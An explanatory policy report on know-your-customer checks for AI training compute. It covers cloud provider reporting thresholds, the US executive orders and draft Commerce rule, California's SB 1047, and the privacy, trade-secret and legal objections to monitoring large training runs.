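# Privacy, evasion and jurisdiction in monitoring AI training compute

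## How training compute is supplied and what a customer check would cover

An AI model learns from data during a training run, one long computation that can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Few developers can afford to build and maintain that much hardware, so many rent it. Governments could therefore try to find out who is training powerful models by requiring the companies that rent out the hardware to identify their customers and report the largest jobs, much as banks must identify customers and report large transactions. Such rules are usually called a know-your-customer (KYC) regime. Microsoft suggested the idea for AI in 2023, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed it in detail for the United States, where most of the companies it would bind are based.

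### Totals and rates

Compute here means the computing power used to train or run AI models. People easily confuse its two measures, which are the total number of arithmetic operations a job takes and the rate at which a machine can perform them, in operations per second. A training run is measured by its total. A cluster, which is a group of AI chips linked so that they can work on one task, is measured by the rate it can reach, even when it is idle. The total is related to the rate as distance is to speed, so a slow cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

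The conversion is simple:

operations = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware fails during a run.

American proposals have most often used a total of 10^26 operations as the threshold above which a duty applies. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 34% utilisation it would perform about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.78 million seconds). A developer would therefore need about 38,000 of these chips to reach the threshold in that time.

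That answer depends heavily on the assumed duration, utilisation and number format, so a chip count means little without them. The same total would need 60,000 H100s if the run lasted 57 days, or if it lasted the full 90 days at 22% utilisation. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the chip's peak rate, so at the same utilisation the run needs about half as many chips, although the total stays at 10^26.

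Compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, already have one part of this calculation because they bill by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim favour a threshold in total operations partly because providers can convert between chip-hours and operations. The run above takes about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost some $165 million at an illustrative price of two dollars each. The bill does not show utilisation, however, so on its own it gives only an upper limit on the operations the customer performed. For this run the limit is almost 3 × 10^26 operations, which is what the same chip-hours would yield at 100% utilisation.

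### Four ways to get a cluster

How much anyone outside the developer can see depends on who owns the chips and who runs them.

The most familiar arrangement is to rent computing power from a large cloud company. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, estimate that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the $180 billion world market for rented infrastructure. Such a provider owns the chips and operates the network between them. It knows who holds the account, who pays, and how many chips the customer has for how long, and it can take basic technical readings of how the hardware is working. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge that this information is probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its size. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn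 what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

Smaller specialist clouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, rent out little except AI chips. They meter and bill as larger clouds do, but they often give one tenant a whole block of bare machines. The tenant installs the software, so the provider may collect fewer readings from inside the machines. The tenant may also be another cloud company, such as Microsoft, which has been CoreWeave's largest customer. In that case, the chip owner knows its own customer but may not know whose model is training on the chips.

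A developer can also buy chips and put them in a leased hall. The landlord supplies floor space, electricity, cooling and guards, but does not run the computers. It knows the name on the lease and how much power the tenant draws, which gives a fair estimate of how many chips are in the hall. At 700 watts each, the 38,000 H100s in the example would draw about 27 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Power draw is much less useful for telling what the chips are doing, because a hall full of chips answering users' questions can use as much power as one training a new model.

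Last, the developer may own the site as well, in which case the on-premise cluster has no outside compute provider. The chip seller knows what it delivered and the electricity company knows the load, but neither can see what the chips are computing. This case matters because, as Heim and colleagues observe, the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud and internet companies or in close partnership with them. They name Meta as a firm that provides compute mainly to itself, and they want the law to treat such a firm as its own provider so that it cannot escape the rules by calling its usage internal. Egan and Heim leave that option open. An ordinary KYC regime, in which a seller checks a buyer, covers the two kinds of cloud, but it covers the leased hall only if the law gives landlords duties too.

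### What banks do

Allison and Triolo trace the concept to finance, where many countries make banks vet customers and report suspicious transactions to catch money laundering and terrorist financing. The practice has five steps.

A bank first identifies the customer. In the United States, it collects a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. It then verifies those details against a passport, a company register or a commercial database. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. US rules have set the ownership threshold at 25%. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for transactions it would not expect from such a customer. Finally, it reports to the authorities.

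American banks file two kinds of report on customers. They file one automatically when a transaction passes a set threshold, such as a cash deposit of more than $10,000. They file the other, a suspicious activity report, when staff judge that something does not fit, and they do not tell the customer. The proposals for compute are modelled mainly on the first kind. Banks can compare an odd payment with decades of known laundering cases, but cloud companies have no similar record to compare an odd training run with.

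### From hackers to training runs

The US effort to apply KYC to computing began as a response to hacking. In 2020 investigators uncovered the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia entered US government networks, partly through cloud services that Microsoft managed. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of foreign customers. These providers rent out processing, storage and networking on which customers can run software of their choice. Hackers had rented servers this way and moved on before anyone could trace them.

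The department had 180 days, as SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* reported at the time. It did not publish even a preliminary request for comments until September 2021. The request drew 21 responses, and the effort then stalled as the industry pushed back. The responses showed that providers collected no uniform set of data and asked little of a new customer, normally an email address and a means of payment.

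President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023, Executive Order 14110, revived the project and gave it a second purpose. It directed Commerce to make US providers report whenever a foreign person dealt with them to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Providers would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services checked identities and passed on the same reports. Until Commerce settled on a definition, the order counted a model as large enough if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Requiring both conditions narrowed the duty considerably. The 38,000 H100s in the earlier example would meet the first condition but not the second, because their combined peak at 16-bit speed is about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second.

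The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published its draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. The draft remains the most detailed official design for customer checks on compute, and its first three steps closely follow the bank model.

Every US provider, including US resellers, would run a written customer identification programme. It would collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses they use or administer the account from. The bureau left out national identification numbers as too burdensome. The provider would also identify each beneficial owner of a company, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% or exercises "substantial control".

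The draft departs from banking in its verification rules. A provider would verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using documents or other methods of its choice, so long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. If it could not, it would have to refuse the account or watch it more closely while it kept trying. American customers would supply the same details, but the provider would not have to check them unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it abroad. This focus on foreign customers followed from the 2021 order, which concerned foreign hackers, but it leaves a large gap in any scheme meant to show who is training powerful models. Heim and colleagues proposed to close the gap by recording and validating domestic customers too, once their use reached the scale of the most advanced models.

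The draft has less on monitoring. The bureau defined "red flags", patterns of activity that might point to cyberattacks, but only asked whether providers should have to report them. The reporting duty, by contrast, was new and specific. A provider would have to report when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could allow that person to train a model meeting the definition. "Knowledge" included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable. The government could infer that awareness from a provider's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a company could not protect itself by declining to look. The duty could begin before training did. According to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, a foreign corporation that signed an agreement to train a qualifying model would already fall under it. According to Allison and Triolo, the report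 would give the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches.

The draft did not specify how large a model had to be to trigger a report. The Secretary of Commerce would set the technical conditions separately, possibly including an amount of training compute, and update them as the technology changed. The Secretary could also impose "special measures", which would bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers from an entire foreign jurisdiction. The rule did not cover foreign subsidiaries of US providers, and it applied to foreign resellers indirectly, through the US companies that supplied them.

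### California's version

While the federal draft was out for comment, California's legislature took up a bill that covered customers of any nationality. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, dealt mostly with the developers of very large models, but one section placed duties on operators of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have to log the IP addresses used for each access, keep its records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

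This went further than the federal draft by covering American customers and requiring operators to find out what the compute was for. It was weaker in that operators would hand over their records only if the attorney general asked, and would have no routine duty to report training runs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size regardless of how risky their use was. SB 53, the narrower AI safety law that California passed a year later, does not require compute providers to check their customers.

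### Where the federal rule stands

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, including its instruction to require the training-run reports and the checks by foreign resellers. He left the 2021 order in place. A presidential notice of March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) extends the national emergency on which the 2021 order rests and lists that order among the steps taken to address it. Commerce therefore still has a presidential mandate to make US providers verify their foreign customers, but it would need a new mandate or an act of Congress to restore the reporting duty as it proposed.

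The department appears to have done nothing with its mandate. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), using a copy of the text collected in March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) summarises the bureau's spring 2025 plans and does not include the draft, although it does include a separate rule on reports from developers and cluster owners. A 2026 summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also omits the draft, but it covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission proves little. A House bill with a text dated January 2026, *To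 require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), is better evidence. It would order Commerce to make US providers verify their foreign customers, which suggests that they are not already required to.

Customer checks have entered American law piecemeal, through export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets certain AI chips go to China on several conditions, one of which is that the recipient applies "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security also required a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.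 To comply with that rule, a data centre has to know where its customers' parent companies are based, but the rule does not require it to tell the government that a customer from anywhere else has begun a training run of 10^26 operations.

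## The case for making cloud providers the checkpoint

Supporters of provider checks want the company that rents out the chips to report large training runs. They point out that training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, because the chips must keep exchanging results. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million at five dollars per chip-hour. They estimated that fewer than a dozen developers were training at that scale.

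A cloud provider could hardly overlook a large order for AI chips. Heim and Egan report that in 2023, a customer who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the cluster for that customer. The provider's sales staff would know before training began who wanted the chips, how many and for how long, and its billing system would record the chip-hours used. The government would mostly be asking the provider to check and pass on information it already holds. Heim and colleagues compare this role to that of airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding when the rules require it. They also expect supervision to be manageable, because far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can run a bank.

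### Rented access and sold chips

The other half of the argument is that governments can control rented compute more finely than chips. An export control determines which country a chip goes to first. After the sale, the exporting government has little control over resale and none over what the owner computes. A buyer can also combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider keeps the chips, so it can recheck the customer during the contract, see how much compute the customer uses, and reduce or end access at any point.

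Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, which they thought would send those customers to foreign clouds and encourage China to build its own. They proposed barring above-threshold rentals to organisations on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology, and letting others rent under government monitoring. They also argued that American developers would probably reach each new level of capability first. Officials would learn of new dangers from those developers' safety tests, and could then tell providers to cut off foreign customers before those customers reached the same level. That plan relied on the 2023 AI order, which required American developers to share their test results. The requirement ended when the order was revoked.

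Cutting off a customer stops the remaining computing, but it cannot recover a model that the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) calls it "currently trivial" to move a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, across borders. To prevent a model from being trained, a provider must act during the run, so it needs a warning well before the total computing reaches the threshold.

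### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft published that document in May 2023, five months before Egan and Heim's paper. It proposed requiring developers of highly capable models to hold a licence, and to train and run those models only in licensed data centres. Microsoft called the approach "KY3C", for knowing one's cloud, customer and content. A developer would have to know that its cloud held a licence. In sensitive cases, the company dealing with a customer would have to know who was using the model. The third duty, labelling AI-made content, has little to do with training.

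To get a licence, a data centre operator would have to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and possibly export controls. Microsoft suggested that operators might also report any use of compute that looked like a large training run, so that a regulator could investigate. A developer could run its own data centre if it met the same standards, so licensing would also cover the on-premise clusters that a seller's ordinary check on a buyer misses.

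Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, took the plan to a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the cloud layer "a key control point" and proposed making customer checks a condition of the operator's licence. But he worried mainly that criminals would use finished models for fraud or theft, and he wanted developers, rather than providers, to give notice of large training runs.

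Microsoft's support helps the case politically, but Microsoft also sells the service that the law would license. Egan and Heim treat its backing as goodwill that regulators can use, and advise the government to bring in outside experts so that the industry does not steer its own regulator. Heim and colleagues concede that new duties could keep smaller companies out of the market and give the largest providers more power.

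### How the Egan and Heim scheme would work

Egan and Heim designed their scheme around training. They first suggested a threshold equal to the number of operations used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. In their later comment they endorsed 10^26 operations, which exempted every model that existed at the time but would cover the next generation.

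The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and keep a running total, with alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who contracted for more compute than the threshold would go through the checks at the outset. Any customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

The checks would resemble those a bank makes on a company opening a large account. The cloud customer would supply proof of incorporation, its legal form, its registered address, its articles of association, a tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board. For each beneficial owner and key member of staff, the provider would collect the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. It would then compare these details with official registers at home and abroad. This is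 more than the Commerce Department's 2024 draft required, but it would apply only to the largest users of AI chips. The draft would have made providers verify every foreign cloud customer.

The customer would also describe in general terms how it planned to use the compute, and identify anyone it was subletting to. The provider would watch for use that did not fit the description, such as signs of training on a cluster rented to run a finished model. It would also keep records of the above-threshold compute it supplied or refused to supply.

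The provider would report a customer that passed the threshold only if it matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, such as a company on the Entity List or one whose owners, directors or managers had strong ties to a country of concern. The profiles might also cover customers with unclear funding, large flows of data to such a country, or requests for far more compute than the leading models of the day typically use. Such a request could warn officials of a sudden jump in capability. A developer that matched no profile would appear in the provider's records, but the government might never hear of it. The 2023 AI order was stricter and called for a report on every qualifying run by a foreign customer.

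Heim and Egan propose monitoring smaller customers only in aggregate. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sharp rise in one country might mean that developers there were splitting up large jobs, or renting compute abroad for small tasks to free their own chips for training.

The government and industry would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If society became better at coping with powerful models, the government could raise it.

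Egan and Heim expect all this to cost little because customers should fall into two groups. Most rent a few chips and will never come near the threshold, while the few who train frontier models plan from the start to far exceed it. Training costs for the two groups differ by orders of magnitude, so providers should have few borderline cases to judge. Banks, by contrast, must check everyone, and American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

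The banks' history also shows that such rules need enforcing. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial fines, a dedicated unit in the Commerce Department, and possibly rewards for employees who report violations.

### One customer, from order to report

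Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles: securing the cluster, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing the rules. A hypothetical start-up can show how these roles would work alongside Egan and Heim's alerts.

The start-up orders 20,000 H100s for 90 days and says it will use them to run a finished model for its customers. At 34% utilisation, the chips would perform about 5.2 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly half the threshold. As Heim and colleagues recommend, the provider has already listed the kinds of cluster it sells that could efficiently train a frontier model, and this one is on the list. The provider therefore checks the company's identity and takes a written declaration of purpose before giving it access to any chips.

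Once the work begins, the provider guards the building, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date and isolates the start-up's machines from those of other tenants. The start-up protects its own accounts and software. Heim and colleagues judge that good practice on both sides would stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

The provider records chip-hours, power use and network traffic. On day 86 the running total passes 50% of the threshold and triggers the first alert. The start-up then asks to keep the cluster for another 90 days, which would push the total over the threshold.

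The provider now compares the records with the declaration. A model serving the public is usually busier by day than by night and sends answers to many outside addresses. This cluster runs at a steady rate, and nearly all its traffic passes between its own machines. This pattern suggests training but does not prove it, so the provider asks for an explanation. The start-up might show that it is training several small models, but in this case it admits that it is training one large model.

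If the law requires notice of such runs, the provider can demand proof that the start-up has notified the government, and can itself report the discrepancy. If the start-up still has not complied when the second alert comes on day 138, the provider can refuse the extension, slow the work or end access before the total reaches 10^26 on day 172. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement, so that a regulator could also act on other intelligence or respond to a violation by means other than cutting off compute.

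The dates in this example depend on the assumed utilisation. If the provider had counted every chip-hour at the chip's peak rate, the total would have reached 10^26 on day 58 instead of day 172. A provider that assumed the peak rate to be cautious would therefore investigate many customers who never come near the threshold, while one that assumed too low a rate would get its alerts too late. Measuring the chips' activity directly would make the estimate more accurate, but some providers do not collect the necessary readings.

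### What the proposals leave open

Egan and Heim acknowledge several gaps. A compute threshold misses small models that could help someone design a chemical weapon, and they leave those models to other safeguards. They also accept that a provider can seldom verify a customer's stated use of compute. Customers might split a job between providers or use shell companies to hide their identities, and strict rules in one country might drive business to another.

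The design is harder to apply to in-house compute, because a company that both develops the model and owns the cluster has every reason to approve its own work. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest protected whistleblowers, outside scrutiny or direct inspection by the regulator. They describe their paper as a conceptual model, not a ready-to-use blueprint. They also point out that the 2024 draft gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

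Later supporters have mostly treated provider checks as one part of a larger system. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a "pause button" that could halt training above a set level worldwide. They list customer checks alongside chip registries, export controls and limits built into the hardware, and warn that the system may collapse if any of its main parts is missing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) covers both provider reporting and Egan and Heim's checks in its review of treaty proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts reporting large foreign cloud jobs and large data centres as one of four kinds of duty that frontier regulation places on companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also includes customer checks, but notes that a customer refused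 by one provider can spread its work across others or go abroad.

### How many customers would cross the threshold

The argument that the burden would be light depends on only a few customers reaching the threshold. That was plausible in 2023 for a threshold of 10^26 operations. But Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, and so expected the number of customers above the threshold to grow. At those rates, training compute would grow 9- to 80-fold in the 38 months from their paper to December 2026. A developer whose largest run in 2023 used a ninth of the threshold would reach it by then at the slower rate, as would one whose largest run used an eightieth at the faster rate.

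This is a projection. The American reporting duty for providers never took effect, so there is no official count of cloud customers above 10^26. Still, the direction is clear enough. Falling prices also let more customers afford such runs. The run that Heim and Egan priced at $350 million would cost less than half as much at two dollars per chip-hour.

The government could keep the number of companies it checks small by raising the threshold as training runs grow. But it would then stop checking runs of the size that caused concern in 2023, even though better algorithms may now produce more capable models with the same compute. A fixed threshold would keep covering those runs, but it would also cover more companies each year. The low costs predicted for the scheme apply if it tracks a handful of leading companies, not if it tracks every company above a given level of capability.

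The gap between small and large customers is also less clear than expected. Egan and Heim note that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a project's total compute to two to four times that of the final training run. A customer could therefore cross 10^26 operations with a final run of only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. Inference, which means running finished models, also adds to the total. A company that used 5,000 H100s only to answer its users' questions would pass 10^26 operations in a little under two years at 34% utilisation. Without a time limit or a reliable way to tell one project from another, the count will eventually catch ordinary businesses that train no large models.

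The evidence on providers is thinner. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which they considered enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these held AI chips. Ten megawatts would power about 14,000 H100s, before cooling, which would need about eight months to reach 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. More energy-efficient chips would shorten that time, bringing a fixed threshold within reach of smaller sites and providers. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), new methods could also let developers train at frontier scale on scattered hardware, although developers still prefer large clusters.

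A shift from training towards inference would weaken the case further. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that customer checks on training usually involve large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs, while checks on inference must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. It also cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through the cloud partly obsolete. That objection applies more to controlling who uses a model than to learning who trained it, because the original developer still needed a large cluster.

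*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes extending the provider's role to inference. Providers would track when the compute used to run a model exceeded the compute used to train it by a set amount, and would report that use unless it was authorised or came from a trusted customer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that misuse may not always take enough compute to stand out. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that such monitoring would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone would have to find out what the customer was using the compute for.

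## The case that monitoring costs customers too much privacy

In comments due in April 2024, cloud companies and civil-liberties groups argued that the Commerce Department's draft rule would create new records about law-abiding customers, which thieves could steal, competitors could exploit and governments could demand. Supporters of provider checks, by contrast, assume that cloud companies would mostly verify and pass on information they already hold.

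Few of them rejected the goal. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, said customer checks could be important if they focused on the most capable models. Microsoft had proposed such checks a year earlier, but its own filing asked Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order behind the rule.

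Much of the opposition arose because the draft combined identity checks on cloud account holders, meant to catch hackers, with reports on a small number of large training runs. The identity checks mainly threatened personal privacy, while the reports threatened business secrets. A rule covering only training runs could therefore avoid some, but not all, of the objections.

### Personal data about customers, owners and staff

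Under the draft, providers would have kept each foreign customer's details for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The details included payment card numbers and the IP address, date and time of each log-in. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) called this disproportionate because it applied to every foreign customer regardless of risk.

The checks would have affected Americans too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking. CDT pointed out that a driver's licence is not enough proof, since foreign visitors can get one. That leaves a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate, and a provider that expects an audit is likely to keep copies. The same problem arises with company ownership. The i2Coalition, a group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, said in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure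 Coalition* (2024) that providers "rarely, if ever" ask who owns a business customer, and that many customers consider the answer commercially sensitive.

CDT worried most about journalists, dissidents and business travellers. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human-rights groups, warned that the stored records would attract hackers and government orders (GNI, 2024). CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) added that foreign governments might demand the records held by resellers, or copy the American rule to find their own critics. The draft rule restricted which employees could see the records but let providers share threat information with one another. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin thought this might include lists of high-risk foreign customers. Someone on such a list could lose service from several companies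 at once.

Commerce replied that many providers already collected this information, and that it had left out national identification numbers to lighten the burden. Providers need a name and a means of payment to bill a customer, but not passports, the names of the customer's owners or two years of old log-in records, so the reply covers only part of what the draft required.

A high threshold answers the objection much better. According to i2Coalition, Commerce assumed that as few as 25 providers would each open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking, or 2,500 to 25,000 new files in total. The group thought the rule might cover more than 17,000 companies, which would create at least 1.7 million files a year at the same rate. If 200 customers crossed a threshold of 10^26 operations and each had to name 25 people, the total would be 5,000 people. Egan and Heim's scheme would collect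 more about each of them, including a home address and a government identification number. But these people own or run organisations that can spend over $100 million on a single job, and banks already hold similar details about many of them.

Deleting records sooner would also help protect customers' privacy. CDT wanted providers to destroy proof of citizenship promptly after checking it, and a regulator would lose almost nothing if they did. BSA wanted providers to keep records for no more than 90 days. A regulator would lose more under that limit, because a customer could do half a training run with one provider, close the account, and start the other half elsewhere four months later, after the first provider had deleted its records.

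European law is harder to satisfy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. CDT and CCIA both expected conflict with these principles. Commerce answered that the data was either unprotected or exempt, but did not say which data was which. The names, home addresses and log-in records of a company's owners and staff are personal data, although the GDPR does not protect companies as such. A legal obligation can justify processing personal data only if it comes from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American rule would not qualify. The provider would probably have to argue that its legitimate interest in complying outweighed the individual's privacy.

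That argument is easier to make for the directors of a company training a frontier model than for every foreign customer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access to registers of beneficial owners as a disproportionate intrusion, but it let authorities and banks keep consulting them. European courts may therefore accept ownership checks if a European law requires them and few people see the results. CCIA also counted sixteen American states with comprehensive privacy laws, but these are a smaller obstacle because they generally let a company do what federal law requires.

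### Trade secrets in a training report

The reports on training runs would have covered far fewer customers but revealed much more about each. Under the draft, each report would have included the size and dates of the run, training practices (including the main type of AI chip), how the model's weights were protected, and any security breach in the past four years that had exposed them.

A competitor could learn a lot from such a report. The end date suggests when a new model will be ready. Comparing the operations with the chip-hours gives utilisation, which shows how efficiently the developer trains. The total can even reveal how much data went into the model. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

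operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If a developer reported using 10^26 operations and later released a model with 500 billion weights, a reader of the report could work out that the model was trained on about 33 trillion tokens. Many developers keep their token counts secret.

Providers would have had to ask customers for most of this information. SIIA (2024), an information-industry trade association with nearly 400 members, said that a provider normally sees only how much compute a customer uses and on what kind of infrastructure. It expected customers to refuse to disclose the rest. The US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents more than 270 American companies, also expected customers to refuse. BSA added that many contracts, and some local laws, restrict a provider's access to its customers' data. The claim that providers already hold the information is therefore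 weakest for the part of the rule that deals with AI.

Foreign developers also complained that, as Gilbert + Tobin observed, the reporting requirement depended only on what the model might be capable of, not on any suspicion about the customer. Allison and Triolo describe a report in which French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

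The draft's vague definitions made these problems worse. It covered any transaction that "could result" in a model with potential uses in hacking or disinformation, and CDT doubted that any large model would fall outside that description. The maximum civil fine was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the $165 million training run described earlier could bring a fine of $330 million. A provider facing such a fine would report whenever it was in doubt, even on customers nobody had reason to investigate. BSA proposed applying the duty only above a fixed amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations.

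American law gives some protection once the information reaches the government. A federal official who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime, and freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information from release. These rules guard against publication, but they do not stop hackers or prevent officials from using what they learn. A foreign developer may fear such use by officials most. The bureau that would have received its training plans also states in BIS (2026) that the United States is committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology".

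A high threshold does little to reduce this harm, because the developers above it have the most valuable secrets. A shorter report helps more, and BSA suggested reporting only the amount of compute, which would leave out the customer's methods and its record of security failures. The size of the run would still be sensitive, and so would its timing, which the date of the report might reveal. Even the regional totals that Heim and Egan proposed could expose a developer if it were the only one in its country training at that scale.

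### Providers that sell rival models

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent compute to AI developers and also sell models of their own. Their customers already depend on them not to misuse what they see. In a January 2025 report, Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships with AI developers could give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information.

The 2024 filings contain little about this risk, probably because most came from groups that represent providers. i2Coalition came closest, in a complaint about resellers, which buy computing power from a larger company and sell it on. Resellers guard their customer lists, and i2Coalition said that handing them to the supplier would cause "significant commercial harm".

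The draft would have given possible competitors a good deal of new information. A foreign developer would have had to tell its provider how it trained its model, how it protected the weights, and what security incidents it had suffered. If the developer rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have sent its report to the American provider, which would have forwarded it to Commerce. So a developer that had avoided dealing directly with a rival could still have ended up describing its training run to that rival.

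The main American law on stored customer records, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, does not help here. It restricts what providers may give the government, but as BSA notes, it lets them disclose records other than the contents of communications to anyone else. The customer has to rely on its contract, trade-secret law, or competition law if the provider is powerful enough. All three work mainly after the damage is done, and a customer may never find out that someone in the provider's model division read its file. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to use business customers' non-public data to compete with them, but it applies to a cloud service only after the European Commission has designated that service.

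A fairly simple solution to this problem, which BSA proposed for other reasons, is for the customer to report directly to the government while the provider only checks that it has done so. The provider would still know the size and timing of the job, as it does now, but it would not learn the customer's methods or security history. Confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data from the provider, could protect the model itself.

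Direct reporting works less well if the provider must also investigate. In Egan and Heim's scheme, the customer describes what it plans to do and the provider watches for signs that the description is false. A provider that finds a discrepancy will ask for an explanation, which may reveal details the customer wants to hide from the provider. An independent auditor could ask the questions instead, at extra cost. Without an auditor, customers still risk revealing some information to a rival provider.

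### What the government may read

The most serious legal objection was to the duty to report, not the duty to keep records. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that the draft would force providers to break the Stored Communications Act. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence.

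The act covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which describes most cloud providers. They may not give customer records to a government body unless it has obtained suitable legal authority, such as a subpoena, or an exception applies. The authority required depends on the kind of information. BSA compared the act's categories with the draft's reporting list, with roughly these results:

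| Information in the report | Category under the act | What officials normally need |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, means of payment | Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| IP addresses and log-in times | Basic subscriber information, according to BSA; CDT thinks they may have stronger protection | Subpoena, or possibly a court order |
| Operations, dates and training practices, if they reveal no communications | Other customer records | Court order |
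| Anything that reveals the substance of a communication | Content | Warrant |

None of these fits a routine report. The court order requires facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation, and training a large model is not a crime. A subpoena is most useful when officials already know which customer interests them, but the purpose of reporting is to tell them. The act has an exception for emergencies, but only those that involve a risk of death or serious injury. It also has an exception for customers who consent. A provider could write consent into its contracts, but a court might not accept consent that the government had made a condition of service.

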